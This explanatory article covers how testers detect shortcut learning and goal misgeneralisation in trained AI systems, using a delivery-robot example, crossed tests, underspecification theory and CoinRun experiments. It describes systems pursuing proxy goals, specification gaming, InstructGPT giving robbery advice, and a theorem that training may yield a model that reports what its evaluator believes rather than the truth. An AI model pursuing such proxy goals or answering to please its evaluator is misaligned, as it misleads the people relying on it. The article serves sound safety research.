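# Testing whether a trained AI system follows a shortcut or the intended goal

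## What a shortcut is and why ordinary testing can miss it

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples or from trial and error, and designers usually judge them by how often they succeed. But quite different rules can produce the same successes. A program that labels photographs of cows correctly may be responding to the animal or to the grass that cows tend to stand on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that relied on the grass and failed when the cow stood on a beach. It also describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The program had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess fairly well from that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

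The grass and the metal token are *cues*, features of the input or surroundings that accompany the intended goal in training. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to achieve. A *shortcut* is a rule that succeeds in training by following a cue instead of that goal. Testers can't detect a shortcut from the training score, because the score is high whether the system follows the cue or the goal. They have to change the conditions and see what the system does, and the right change depends on which rule they suspect.

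### A robot, a parcel and a red lamp

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot to fetch a parcel in practice rooms produced by a computer program, the generator. The wallpaper and flooring vary from room to room, but the robot always enters by the same door, the walls and furniture are always in the same places, and the parcel is always in the far corner under a red lamp.

The robot learns by reinforcement learning. It tries movements and receives a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts it so that movements followed by high reward become more likely. For example, in the mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), reaching the goal object earned 1 point and each step that didn't reach it subtracted 0.1. The robot's reward could work the same way, with a point for picking up the parcel. Training produces a policy,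 which is a rule that links what the robot senses to what it does.

At least three policies would score 100 per cent in these rooms. A parcel-seeker recognises the parcel and drives to it. A lamp-seeker drives to the red lamp and picks up whatever is under it. A route-repeater ignores its camera and repeats one memorised sequence of moves, such as driving a set distance forward, turning left, then driving forward again. All three collect the same reward in every practice room, so training on that reward does not favour the parcel-seeker over the other two. Here is what each would do in four tests.

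| Test | Parcel-seeker | Lamp-seeker | Route-repeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New rooms from the same generator | Fetches the parcel | Fetches the parcel | Fetches the parcel |
| (b) The tester moves the parcel to another corner and leaves the lamp | Fetches the parcel | Drives to the lamp and misses the parcel | Drives to the old corner and misses the parcel |
| (c) The tester switches off the lamp but leaves the ceiling lights on | Fetches the parcel | Has nothing to steer by | Fetches the parcel |
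| (d) The robot starts at another door, or the walls move; the parcel stays under the lamp | Fetches the parcel | Fetches the parcel | Ends up in the wrong place or against a wall |

Moving the parcel exposes both shortcuts but doesn't show which one a system follows, because the lamp still hangs in the corner where the memorised route ends. Switching off the lamp exposes only the lamp-seeker, and changing the start or the layout exposes only the route-repeater. An engineer who worried about new buildings and ran only test (d) would therefore approve the lamp-seeker for delivery.

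Small choices in a test's design can also hide a shortcut. If the tester in (b) had moved the lamp but not the parcel, the route-repeater would have fetched the parcel and looked like a parcel-seeker. In a small room with the lamp off, a wandering lamp-seeker may bump into the parcel by chance, so a careful tester also checks how often a robot that ignored the goal would succeed.

Unlike test (a), tests (b), (c) and (d) each introduce a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those the system encounters later.

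### Why more rooms of the same kind do not help

The standard safeguard in machine learning is the *held-out test*, which uses cases that the designers kept out of training. Usually they shuffle one collection of data and set part of it aside, so the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Test (a) is a held-out test of this sort. A held-out test can also use cases from a different source. Using one name for both causes much confusion, because "held-out" means only that the system has not seen the cases before, whether or not the conditions differ from those in training.

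A same-source test does catch overfitting, which is the learning of details that hold only for the particular training cases. A robot that had stored a separate set of moves for each wallpaper would stop at a new wallpaper, and test (a) would show it. But the parcel-seeker and the lamp-seeker act differently only in a room where the parcel lies away from the lamp. The generator makes no such rooms, so both robots score 100 per cent however many new rooms are tested. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that two goals "may be behaviourally indistinguishable during training but not out of distribution", that is, in situations unlike those of training.

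Occasional errors in the generator would do little to reveal the shortcut. If it placed the parcel away from the lamp in 1 room out of 200, the lamp-seeker would still score 99.5 per cent on a same-source test, and most engineers would attribute the missing half point to noise.

In a small experiment with the same structure, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched the category, so it had learned the position rule. A person would almost certainly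 have gone by shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule.

The rule a system learns depends partly on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that their network was "fully connected", with every unit in a layer linked to every unit in the next, and that a convolutional network, whose design makes position harder to use, could not have taken that shortcut. Design also matters in much larger systems. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several robot-control models on identical data and found that some followed a misleading visual cue while others did not. SmolVLA, one of the smallest, showed no shortcut behaviour. Replacing its image and language component with one from another model generally led to more shortcut behaviour, even when the replacement scored better on general benchmarks. Inspecting the training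 data can therefore reveal that a shortcut is available, but only testing the trained system can show whether the system uses it.

### Setting the cue against the goal

Test (b) is the simplest case of a *crossed test*, which pairs cues and goals in combinations absent from training, so that following one means missing the other. Gerigk and colleagues describe the general method. Their robots receive camera images and a written instruction. In training, task A always comes with cue A and task B with cue B. In the test, the experimenters swap the cues, so the instruction for A comes with cue B and the instruction for B with cue A. In one set-up, the cue was the camera's viewpoint and the tasks were to pick up a bowl from one of two places. The robot reaches for the correct bowl if it follows the instruction and for the other bowl if it follows the viewpoint.

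Besides the success rate, this design yields a *shortcut rate*, the share of crossed test cases in which the system follows the cue. In the bowl tasks, Gerigk and colleagues counted a case as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl's position when it first closed. A case cannot be both a success and a shortcut, but many can be neither. If a robot succeeds in 20 per cent of crossed cases, the success rate alone does not show how often in the other 80 per cent it reached smoothly for the wrong bowl and how often it moved aimlessly.

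Vision researchers had used the same idea earlier and called it cue conflict. They made a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin texture. Standard image classifiers labelled it an elephant, whereas people identify such pictures by their outline.

Geirhos and colleagues propose three requirements for a good test under changed conditions: a clear distribution shift, a well-defined right answer, and difficulty for most current models. White noise, for example, is clearly unlike a photograph, but it has no correct label, so a classifier's answer cannot be marked right or wrong. Requiring difficulty suits a benchmark meant to spur progress, but it is less suited to measuring how common shortcuts are, because it selects the tests that models fail.

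A crossed test also has to cross the cue that the system uses. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats navigated a maze, apparently by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. Rearranging the colours would not have revealed this if each paint had kept its odour. Similarly, the delivery robot that passes all four tests in the table may seek either parcels or brown cardboard. To find out, we would need to test it in a room with an empty cardboard box.

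### Competent failure, incompetent failure and a bad reward

Talk of a robot "seeking" a lamp is shorthand. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) adopt the intentional stance, a convention from philosophy under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. This definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally.

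In this sense, the lamp-seeker in test (b) has a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that it appears to pursue and that coincided with the intended goal in training. It crosses the room efficiently and avoids the furniture, but arrives at the wrong place. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system fails in a new situation by competently pursuing a proxy goal. The route-repeater that drives into a wall in test (d) shows a *capability failure*, because it no longer acts competently towards any goal.

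In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues test the distinction on a small grid with policies much like the robot's. One policy reliably went to the square where the goal had been during training. Another had memorised a path and got stuck when its starting square was moved. A third reached the goal wherever it was. The researchers then calculated how likely each path was to come from an agent heading for some square, rather than a mechanism that merely maps situations to moves. The probability was 0.9999 for both the policy that reached the goal and the one that went to the old square, but 0.07 for the memorised path. The method therefore separates competent from incompetent failure, though the researchers concede the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

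The difference matters mostly because of risk. Koch and colleagues argue that an incompetent system causes accidents, whereas a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do arbitrarily badly on the intended one, and does worse the more capable it is. However, the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest, because it depends on the test as well as the policy. The lamp-seeker competently pursues the wrong goal when the lamp is on and the parcel is elsewhere, but the same policy may just wander when the lamp is off, which looks like a capability failure.

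Both kinds of failure differ from a badly specified reward. If the company had awarded the point for stopping under the lamp, on the assumption that the parcel would be there, the lamp-seeker would be doing exactly what it was rewarded for. This is usually called specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving what the designers meant. Koch and colleagues' later version gives a practical way to tell the cases apart, by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. A high score means the reward is at fault, while a low score means the reward was sound and the system learned something else from it.

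*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which the reward was correct. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and it trained alongside an expert agent that did so. It learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, and kept following it while its reward went negative.

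Outside such toy worlds, the question can be hard to settle. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* (2022), a companion post from the same team, discusses InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that would explain in detail how to rob a grocery store. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, so the answer looks like a misgeneralised goal. But OpenAI had also told the people who rated its answers in training to put helpfulness first, and they might have rewarded the robbery advice. The InstructGPT researchers guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another. Whether the model misgeneralised therefore depends on how the raters would have judged a polite refusal, which nobody recorded.

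### Where the terms came from

Geirhos and colleagues used "shortcut learning" as a collective name for observations that had accumulated under other labels: "dataset bias" in machine learning, "unintended cue learning" in the study of animals, "surface learning" in education, and the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. One definition, in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), requires that the misleading feature carry information in training that the proper feature lacks. If the robot can always see the parcel, the lamp gives it no extra information, so the lamp-seeker is not taking a shortcut by that definition, although it is by the plain definition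 above.

Researchers concerned with the safety of advanced AI developed the vocabulary of goals separately. Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) proposed measuring robustness along two axes, capabilities and alignment, and observed that some systems would be better off totally confused in a new situation than competent at the wrong objective. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) named the two properties "capability robustness" and "objective robustness". A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted beneath Hubinger's essay, disputed the usefulness of the split, predicting that performance would rise smoothly with more computing power and data, with no clear divide between the two properties.

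In 2021, Koch and colleagues published what they believed were the first experimental demonstrations of "objective robustness failure", a term they took from Hubinger. In one experiment, they trained an agent to collect a coin at the far right of each level in the video game CoinRun. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. In the later version of their paper, they switched to "goal misgeneralization", the term used in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the research paper behind DeepMind's post. They wanted to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. Rohin Shah of DeepMind had suggested the new name, and Brown and Young still use it in the same sense in 2026.

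## What theory says a test can and cannot identify

The delivery robot could have learned any of at least three policies that earn the same reward in its practice rooms. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure could return many different models that do about equally well on a held-out test from the same source as the training data. Engineers who select on that score alone get an arbitrary one of these models. Which one they get can depend on details nobody meant to matter, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

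D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the shortcut scores better than the intended rule in training. One example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case the most accurate model had to use the ink. The robot's case is different as long as it can always see the parcel, because a robot that seeks the parcel then scores as well as one that seeks the lamp. A structural failure should appear in every well-trained copy, but with underspecification one copy may fail where another succeeds, so engineers have to test the copy they mean to use.

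A simple epidemic model shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Suppose early case counts grow at 0.2 per day. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit that growth. But the first pair implies that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies about 5 per cent. More early case counts can't distinguish between the pairs, because both predict the same counts. A separate measurement of how long patients stay infectious could.

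The same thing happens in large networks. When D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, accuracy varied about twenty times as much on heavily pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. They also analysed a simplified neural network mathematically and showed that two such networks with different random starting weights have practically the same error on data like the training data. Yet for either network, there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. This year's model may therefore pass a test that exposed a weakness in last year's, even if it has an equally serious weakness somewhere else.

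### Working back from behaviour to a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the obstacles into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* arises because some different reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment. For example, doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent should do. A constant reward is a special case. It makes all behaviour equally good, so no observation can exclude it. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when the observed behaviour fits two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some environment the observer has not tried.

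One example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on another square, y, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. The agent's route in this maze fits both explanations, but the observer can move the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y has some value. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which shows roughly how the two values compare.

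Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can build any environment, a few are enough to estimate how much the agent values every state. The observer first finds the most valued state through a knockout tournament. In each experiment, the states are paired off and the agent chooses within every pair, which eliminates half of the remaining candidates. A second tournament finds the least valued state. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The observer adjusts the odds after each choice to narrow the estimates for all the states at the same time. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 1 per cent of the range, the method takes about 27 experiments, with ten for each tournament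 and seven for the gambles.

Real testers have much less freedom, so Amin and Singh also tried a version in which the observer could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. A "greedy" method chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as it could guarantee. The best result from a single maze was a worst error on any square of above 5 points. After 25 mazes, the greedy method's worst error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, possibly because new mazes of the same general type added little information. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise uses several tasks to remove the ambiguity. It points out that most earlier work aimed to mimic good behaviour in the same environment,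 where the ambiguity does little harm.

These results are encouraging for crossed tests, but they assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, including new ones. A trained network may not. If the route-repeater drove into a wall in a new building, an observer who made this assumption would have to conclude that it valued the spot beside the wall. Testers therefore need a way to decide whether behaviour is directed at a goal before they ask which goal.

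### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of Koch and colleagues' paper, offer a definition that can be applied to recorded paths. It spells out the comparison behind their grid experiment, between an "agent" that mostly takes good steps towards a goal and a "device" that just maps each observation to a move. Since nobody knows which goal or which device to consider, they average over many:

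- agent likelihood = the sum, over all candidate goals, of (the prior weight of the goal × the probability that an agent with this goal takes this path)
- device likelihood = the sum, over all candidate devices, of (the prior weight of the device × the probability that this device takes this path)

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths there are, on average, more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. In the small grid world, the candidate goals were the squares an agent could reach, and the candidate devices were all the rules that choose a move based on the type of cell directly ahead. Both explanations allowed for some random moves. The results are below, and lower misfit means a better explanation.

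| Path | Misfit as agent (−log likelihood) | Misfit as device (−log likelihood) | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy knows one memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation measures only competence, so the reward has to distinguish the right square from the wrong one. The result for the memorised path was less decisive than the others, at odds of about 14 to 1 against an agent. Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths by rule rather than taking them from trained networks. For instance, the misgeneralising policy took a shortest route to the old square, and the incompetent one took random steps until it happened on the memorised path. The table shows that the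 formula classifies clear cases correctly, which is much easier than classifying the half-competent behaviour of a real network.

DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* adds the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. A system is "capable" if engineers could tune it to do the task well quickly compared with training a system from scratch, for example by giving it a little extra training or, for a language model, a better prompt. For goal misgeneralisation, the system must have this capability, not behave as if pursuing the intended goal, and behave as if pursuing some other goal.

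The two definitions classify some robots differently. For example, a lamp-seeking robot's camera may be too coarse to show a brown parcel on a brown carpet. When the tester moves the parcel, the robot drives efficiently to the lamp. This is goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition, since the path is goal-directed and the reward is low. It is a capability failure under DeepMind's, because no brief retraining will make the robot see the parcel.

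Langosco and colleagues' definition gives two verdicts on the route-repeater, even though its policy never changes. When only the parcel moves, the robot takes the same path as an agent that wants to be in the old corner. When the starting door changes, it looks like a device. DeepMind's definition would probably classify both results as capability failures, because a robot that ignores its camera may need nearly as much training to find parcels as a new robot would.

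DeepMind's extra condition is closer to what an engineer needs to know, because a robot that could fetch the parcel but goes elsewhere needs a different repair from one that cannot find it. But every verdict requires a retraining experiment, and the condition depends on the word "quickly", for which the paper gives no threshold. The DeepMind researchers call their definition of capability provisional. Langosco and colleagues' version needs only recordings and a list of candidate goals, but that list is hard to draw up outside a grid.

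*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a third, stricter definition. The system must behave optimally in training, and in the new situation it must behave optimally for some other goal while doing very badly on the intended one. Few real systems are optimal at anything, but this definition makes it possible to prove theorems.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The central argument of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is short, and the robot can stand in for the general case.

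1. A set of training situations is *ambiguous* between two goals if, in each situation, exactly the same policies are best for both. The practice rooms are ambiguous between reaching the parcel and reaching the lamp.
2. The two goals *diverge substantially* if there is some situation in which every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly on the first. A room with the parcel in another corner is such a situation.
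3. Imagine a robot that is perfect at reaching the lamp everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, it is also perfect at reaching the parcel in every practice room.
4. A training procedure that might return any robot that is perfect in the practice rooms might therefore return this one, which will fail when the parcel moves.

The paper applies this to honesty. Suppose developers train a system to report whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. If the engineer never makes a mistake during training, "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would believe" earn identical marks. The two rules give different answers later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. The paper proves that a training strategy cannot guarantee an honest system if it relies on feedback about behaviour and does not distinguish between systems that perform perfectly in training.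 A companion result shows that if the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the system can learn to predict them, then every system that performs optimally in training will copy them.

The theorem rules out only certainty. Its proof shows that training might produce the lamp-seeker, but not how probable that is. The condition of indifference is also weak, because the formal definition concerns what training may produce "for all the developers know". Actual training methods favour some rules over others, which is why some of Gerigk and colleagues' robot models took a shortcut and others trained on the same data did not. The theorem would not apply to a developer who understood those tendencies well enough, and it does not cover methods that inspect a system's internal workings instead of its behaviour.

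The theorem concerns training strategies and does not rule out detecting the wrong goal with tests. Step 2 assumes that the two goals lead to different behaviour in some situation, and a tester who finds that situation can see the difference. If the robot drives past the parcel to the lamp in room after room, the tester can conclude that it does not reliably seek the parcel.

If the robot instead passes with the parcel in every corner, the same argument applies to a longer list of situations. The goal of reaching brown cardboard still fits every practice room and every test room. If the engineers kept retraining the robot until it passed, the test rooms became part of the training strategy and the theorem applies directly to the enlarged set. If they only watched, step 3 still limits what they can infer, because each pass rules out only the goals that would have produced a failure. This is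 consistent with Amin and Singh's positive result, which assumes a fixed list of states, an agent that always acts optimally and an observer who can build every environment. If any of these assumptions fails, some candidate goals may survive.

A further difficulty in the honesty case is that the tester must know the right answer to mark a crossed test. For code, a tester can plant a subtle fault and check whether the system reports it or gives the answer an unsuspecting engineer would give. But this works only for faults that somebody knows about. Where nobody can establish the truth, nobody can tell the honest answer from the imitation, even if the two differ.

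### How far one result should move an engineer

A test result can change the odds even when it can't give certainty. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that her robot is the parcel-seeker, a 40 per cent chance that it is the lamp-seeker, and a 20 per cent chance that it is a mixed robot, which responds to both objects and drives to whichever is nearer. Similar mixtures do occur. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. The agent was trained on short games in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, its behaviour fell between preferring shields only when there were monsters and always preferring them.

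The engineer now tests the robot in crossed rooms, where the parcel and the lamp are in different corners and each is nearer to the door half of the time. Allowing for slips, she expects the parcel-seeker to fetch the parcel in 95 per cent of rooms and the mixed robot in 50 per cent. She expects the lamp-seeker to bump into the parcel in 5 per cent. This last figure is the *accidental success rate*, or how often a system that ignores the goal would reach it by chance.

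She applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the result she saw, then rescaling so that the three add up to 100 per cent. After one success, the products are 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for the parcel-seeker, 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for the lamp-seeker and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the mixed robot. They add up to 0.50, so she divides each by 0.50. The later columns show the same calculation for longer runs, treating each room as an independent trial.

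| Policy | Before testing | 1 success in 1 room | 5 successes in 5 rooms | 6 successes in 10 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel-seeker | 40% | 76% | 98% | 1% |
| Lamp-seeker | 40% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Mixed robot | 20% | 20% | 2% | 99% |

One success in a test room makes the lamp-seeker very unlikely but doesn't change the probability of the mixed robot. It takes several rooms to tell a robot that follows the parcel from one that follows it half the time. Six successes out of ten point overwhelmingly to the mixed robot, although a tester with a pass mark of 50 per cent would have approved it. In an ordinary practice room, all three policies succeed equally often, so a success doesn't change any of the probabilities.

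The arrangement of the rooms matters as much as their number. Suppose the engineer always puts the parcel nearer to the door than the lamp. The mixed robot then fetches the parcel as reliably as the parcel-seeker, and the odds stay at 2 to 1 in favour of the parcel-seeker however many rooms she tests. After a hundred successes, she should still think there is a 33 per cent chance that she has the mixed robot. To tell the two apart, she has to vary how strongly each object attracts the robot, and include rooms where the lamp is close and the parcel is far away.

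The calculation also shifts probability only among the policies on her list. The 98 per cent after five successes is the combined probability of all the policies that would fetch the parcel in those rooms, including the cardboard-seeker and any others she has not thought of.

### Choosing a test when nobody knows the cue

An engineer who has no particular cue in mind can use other models to search for one. She trains several that agree on the training data, runs them on a large pool of unlabelled cases from elsewhere, and looks at where their answers differ. If one model has learned to find lamps and another to find parcels, they will disagree on exactly the pictures where the parcel is not under the lamp. These are the crossed tests she needs, and she can then run the actual robot on them. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a related safeguard for systems in use, in which several models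 run side by side and a person decides whenever they disagree. It warns that requiring unanimity may be too cautious.

Retraining the same model may not be enough, because every copy may learn the same easy shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call their version of the method conservative because small changes to training produce only some of the models that would fit the data. *Diversification methods* deal with this by penalising models for agreeing. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied two of them for image classifiers, D-BAT and DivDis. Both train models to be accurate on the labelled training data and to differ on a separate, unlabelled set. D-BAT trains one model normally and then trains a second to disagree with it. DivDis trains its models together and pushes their answers towards statistical independence,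 so that knowing one model's answer does not help predict the other's. Afterwards, a person chooses which model to keep, or the models are compared on a few labelled cases from the new conditions.

Both methods are sensitive to the choice of unlabelled data, specifically to how often the shortcut gives the right answer on it. Benoit and colleagues analysed a simple two-dimensional task in which the first model has learned the shortcut. When the shortcut was always wrong on the unlabelled data, D-BAT's second model learned the intended rule, while a version of DivDis that trains its models one after the other learned a rule halfway between the shortcut and the intended rule. When the shortcut was right half the time, this version of DivDis learned the intended rule, and D-BAT learned only the reverse of the shortcut. An engineer would therefore need to know how often the shortcut is wrong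 on her unlabelled data to choose the right method, which is difficult because she is using the method to find a shortcut she doesn't know.

In the experiments, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabelled data moved away from the mix that suited the method. Using the second-best choice of network design and prior training lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Altering the unlabelled data could also make one design learn the intended rule while another did no better than guessing, or reverse that outcome. Training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement, which is disappointing if a system may have several shortcuts available. These figures assume a perfect judge who always picks the best model at the end.

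An engineer who wants only test cases can tolerate some of this, because even a poor second model may help find a room worth testing. But models cannot disagree about something that never varies in either set of data. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of an assistant that learned to arrange its user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and might go on booking restaurants during it. Its training data included no pandemic, and neither would unlabelled data from the same years. Likewise, if the ceiling lights are on in every building that the robot company photographs, disagreement between models will not lead anyone to test the robot in the dark.

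## Experiments that separate the cue from the goal in game-playing agents

Video games suit crossed tests because a program generates the levels, so a small change to the program can move the goal away from its usual spot in thousands of them. Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiments on adapted games from Procgen, OpenAI's collection of simple arcade games. Their networks took the screen's pixels as input and chose the moves. The researchers typically trained each network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

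Networks that train on few levels tend to memorise sequences of moves, as the route-repeater did, and fail on new levels. To produce an agent that competently pursued the wrong goal, the researchers needed levels varied enough to teach general skill and a cue that hardly varied.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the agent controls a figure that starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else scores. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it at a random spot that the figure could reach, and the agent generally ran past it.

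The researchers then trained a series of agents on mixtures in which some levels had randomly placed coins. They counted how often each agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and how often it reached the end without the coin on levels with randomly placed coins. Separate counts are useful because an agent that plays badly and dies early also misses coins. Agents ran past the coin much less often when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and raising that share reduced this failure further.

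The DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* using a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their results, averaged over ten training runs, showed the same failure. The failure disappeared when they spread the training coins over the last fifth of the level. Those agents collected coins placed anywhere, although they had never seen one in the first four-fifths during training. In this game, at least, training did not have to cover every position the coin might later take.

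### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs to the right and ignores coins will still hit them often, because many lie on its path. The number of coins collected therefore means little unless we know how often such an agent hits them by accident. Three teams estimated that rate in different ways.

Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would have hit the coin if it had been invisible. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of the level hit the coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour. The DeepMind team hid the coin from its trained agent and found that the agent's reward was almost unchanged, which suggests that the coin had no influence. In *CoinRun*, a paper named after the game, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and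 moving down and to the right. The program collected the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, while their trained agent collected it in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels.

The trained agent's 59 per cent is only 3.63 percentage points above the baseline, a program with no information about the coin. Without that comparison, 59 per cent could be mistaken for a partial success. Armstrong and colleagues think even that difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, since an agent that survives longer runs into more coins. They also watched the agent play and, in one level, saw it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

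A success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the intended goal if an agent following the cue would often succeed by accident. In the robot example, the parcel-seeker reached the parcel in 95 per cent of rooms and the lamp-seeker bumped into it in 5 per cent, so one success multiplied the odds that the robot was a parcel-seeker rather than a lamp-seeker by 19. If the lamp-seeker had bumped into the parcel in 55.5 per cent of rooms, one success would have multiplied those odds by only 1.7.

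It also takes many levels to detect a gap as small as 3.63 points. Suppose a tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no real gap. For two agents with success rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of levels, the number of levels needed for each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With rates of 0.5913 and 0.5550, this gives 7.85 × 0.489 ÷ 0.00132, or about 2,900 levels per agent. With 100 levels each, the measured gap would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, twice the true gap. Even with 1,000 levels each, the tester would miss the gap more often than not. She could use fewer levels if she ran both agents on the same ones, because some levels are easy or hard for both.

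A large sample can show that a gap exists, but not what caused it. If the trained agent scores higher because it survives longer, testing it on 50,000 levels will confirm the difference without showing that the agent pursues the coin. Hiding the coin from the same agent is a better control than a scripted program, because the agent keeps its skill at surviving. The calculation also accounts only for chance differences between levels. A second network trained from different random starting weights might score differently.

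The baseline also affects how effective a remedy appears. Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary method called ACE, which examined images from 50 of the new levels without reward information. It produced two candidate goals, in effect "get the coin" and "get to the right". A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. In the other version, a person picked the coin goal, and the agent then practised on the new kind of level using its own estimate of the reward. The last column below estimates how often each agent went for the coin on purpose. It is the agent's success rate minus the accidental rate, divided by the share of levels in which the scripted program missed the coin.

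| Agent | Coins collected | Points above the scripted program | Implied share of deliberate successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 55.50% | 0 | 0% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 8% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 22% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 | 36% |

The rise from 59 to 72 per cent more than quadrupled the margin over the baseline. A tester would need only about 135 levels per agent to detect the 16.20-point gap. The last column probably overstates deliberate success because it applies a clumsy program's accidental success rate to skilled agents, and the true figure for the ordinary agent could be zero.

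### Moving right or going to the wall

An agent that runs past the coin could have any of several other goals. The training coins lay next to the end wall, so "keep moving right" and "go to the wall" would have earned the same reward. To separate these two goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

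They then examined the system's *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training method pairs it with an *actor*, which chooses the moves. During training, the algorithm makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. The two parts share most of the layers that process the image, but only the actor affects play after training.

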